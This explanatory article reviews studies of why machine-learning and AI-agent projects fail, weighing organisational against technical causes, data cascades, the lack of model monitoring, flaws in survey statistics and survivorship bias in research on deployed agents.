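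Teams also get "stuck with proof of concepts". Data scientists keep improving a model's accuracy, but even successful models never become products because users don't need them or nobody has worked out how to present them. The study attributes this to managers who want machine learning because competitors have it, and to teams that never agree on a measure of success that matters to customers.

Hiring can also cause problems. One company needed people to build and maintain data pipelines but kept hiring data scientists. A speaker who asked why was told that the job title had "data" in it. At another company, a developer wrote the data-processing code in Scala, which nobody else on the team normally used, and his colleagues struggled to maintain the code.

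The study's index lists badly chosen machine learning products in 34 of the 73 recordings and the handover of models in 27. Mailach and Siegmund warn against reading these counts as a ranking of severity. Speakers at community events also choose stories that their audience will enjoy, and a story about poor hiring decisions is more entertaining than one about incompatible libraries.

For a 2024 study, RAND interviewed 65 experienced data scientists and engineers about why AI projects fail. The most common root cause they reported was that leaders misunderstood the problem the model was supposed to solve, or failed to explain it. The others were a lack of suitable data, a focus on new technology rather than users' real problems, weak infrastructure, and problems too difficult for AI.

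### Bad data that nobody notices

Some of the worst data problems start long before anyone sees their effects. Sambasivan and colleagues named these "data cascades" in 2021, and Shankar and colleagues explain the term as errors that compound over time. One of the community recordings includes the case of a developer whose model worked well on its training data but behaved strangely in live use. He discovered by chance that the training data came from only one of several streams.

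Delayed feedback makes a cascade harder to stop. One engineer in finance told Shankar and colleagues that a model's results arrived at least two weeks late, if they arrived at all. A company that retrains daily would train 14 more models in those two weeks, all on data that might contain the same fault.

*ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring* (Zimelewicz, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 188 practitioners in 25 countries between January and April 2022 and concluded that fewer than half of deployed projects had their models monitored. A third of respondents put the share below 20%, while about a fifth put it above 80%.

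The answers came in bands, so the average can't be calculated exactly. It would be 32% if every answer were at the bottom of its band and 52% if every answer were at the top, so "fewer than half" is likely but not certain. The figure is also an average of people's estimates, so someone who worked on two projects counts as much as someone who worked on 50.

The survey's margins of error are much too small. A third of respondents answered "below 20%", and the paper gives an interval of 32.8% to 33.3% for that share. With 160 answers, the usual method gives about 26% to 40%. The published interval seems to describe the average of 1,000 simulated samples, which varies far less than a single sample of 160 people. Even the wider interval assumes a random sample, but the researchers recruited respondents through partner companies and social media.

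Still, the result agrees fairly well with the later survey that Murphy and Underwood cite, in which half of practitioners did not monitor their live models. Staff at a company that doesn't monitor its models may not know of any failures to report to an interviewer.

### Technical or organisational?

These studies disagree partly because they asked different people about different things:

| Study | Who spoke | What the researchers looked for | Main difficulties |
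|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Developers of agents | How working agents are built and tested | Reliability |
| Shankar and colleagues | Engineers with live models | How engineers build, test and monitor models | Late feedback, false alarms, unusual bugs |
| Zimelewicz and colleagues | Data scientists, project leaders, developers | Problems at each stage of a project | Infrastructure, connecting to old software |
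| Mailach and Siegmund | Mostly managers and leaders | Problems within and between teams | Separated teams, poor communication, weak leadership |

The way Mailach and Siegmund selected recordings made some of these answers more likely. They began by searching transcripts for the word "team" and keeping the recordings in which a speaker discussed social or organisational difficulties. They later chose more recordings by title and topic, using the themes they had already found. A talk entirely about slow databases would have had little chance of being included. The study is good evidence that organisational problems exist and of the forms they take, but it can't show that they outnumber technical ones.

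The technical studies had the opposite bias. Shankar and colleagues wanted to learn what tools engineers needed, and asked about building, testing and repairing models. Paleyes and colleagues left out the stage at which a company decides what it needs, where many of the managers' complaints begin. They included "mixed team dynamics", but as part of the technical work of connecting a model to other software.

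Organisational causes came up even in the technical interviews. A manager of engineers at a bank told Shankar and colleagues that many projects fail because teams don't measure anything of value to the business. Other engineers said that when a colleague left, nobody could interpret the data checks that person had written. RAND's interviewees, who were also technical, blamed leaders. This makes it harder to dismiss the organisational explanation as something only managers believe, although engineers may find it easier to blame their managers than themselves.

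In many cases the two accounts describe the same event. Suppose the bank's data scientists finish a fraud model and the engineers take six weeks to rewrite it for the live system. An engineer would say that the bank lacks shared code for computing features. A manager would say that the two groups should be one team. If either shared code or a joint team alone would cut the delay to two weeks, the lack of each accounts for four of the six weeks, and both people are right. The delay can't be divided into technical and organizational percentages, because the two would add up to more than 100%.

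A case from Shome and colleagues is just as hard to classify. Developers at one company didn't tell the operations team about certain decisions, to save time on coordination. Somebody then changed a database query that fed a model. Nothing crashed, but the data was wrong, and the errors spread into business decisions. The participant who described the case said the damage could have come "close to millions of euros". The company responded with a technical fix, automatic alerts, although a conversation between the teams might have prevented the problem.

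The label matters when a company decides what to do next. Mailach and Siegmund note that shared tools, such as a central store of features, often ease the symptoms while the teams stay as separate as before. Adding such tools can still be sensible, since a bank can install software in a few months but may need years to reorganise its departments. The tools won't help if the model solves a problem that no customer has.

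### Projects that nobody interviewed

An interview can reveal a cause that researchers hadn't thought of, such as a training set that left out most of the data, but it is much weaker evidence of how much a cause matters. Suppose 80% of the people who worked on failed projects say the goals were unclear. If the goals were also unclear in 80% of successful projects, then unclear goals made no difference to the chance of success. None of these studies compared similar failed and successful projects in this way.

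People also describe a project's problems differently once they know how the project ended. A team may remember months of changing requirements as healthy experimentation if its model reached customers, but as chaos if the project was cancelled.

Studying only deployed systems also cannot show whether a practice helps an agent reach production. For example, 68% of deployed agents stop within ten steps, but a step limit could still make success less likely. Suppose 800 teams set such a limit and 68 of them succeed, while 200 teams set no limit and 32 of them succeed. The limit would appear in 68% of deployed agents, even though teams without one were almost twice as likely to succeed (16% against 8.5%).

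Pan and colleagues partly address this by reporting results for all the systems in their survey, including prototypes and research projects. Agents in this larger group ran for more steps before a person intervened. They take this as a sign that teams deliberately limit agents to keep them reliable, and the interviews support this reading. But only 29 of the 89 answers to that question came from outside the deployed group. Some of those systems were research projects that nobody meant to release, and some prototypes may get a step limit just before launch. The comparison can't show whether an agent without such limits would have failed.

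The study's interviews and survey also differ on the software teams use to run agents. Of the 20 interviewed teams, 17 had written their own code, but 61% of deployed systems in the survey used a ready-made framework. Two of the interviewed teams had started with a framework and later replaced it, so the interviews may have reached more mature products. The samples are too small and too different for either figure to guide a company's choice.

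The interviewers' list of questions included one about prototypes that a team had abandoned, and why, but all 20 systems they studied were in use. They found many of their participants through professional contacts and at events about AI agents, which people whose companies had given up on agents would have had little reason to attend.
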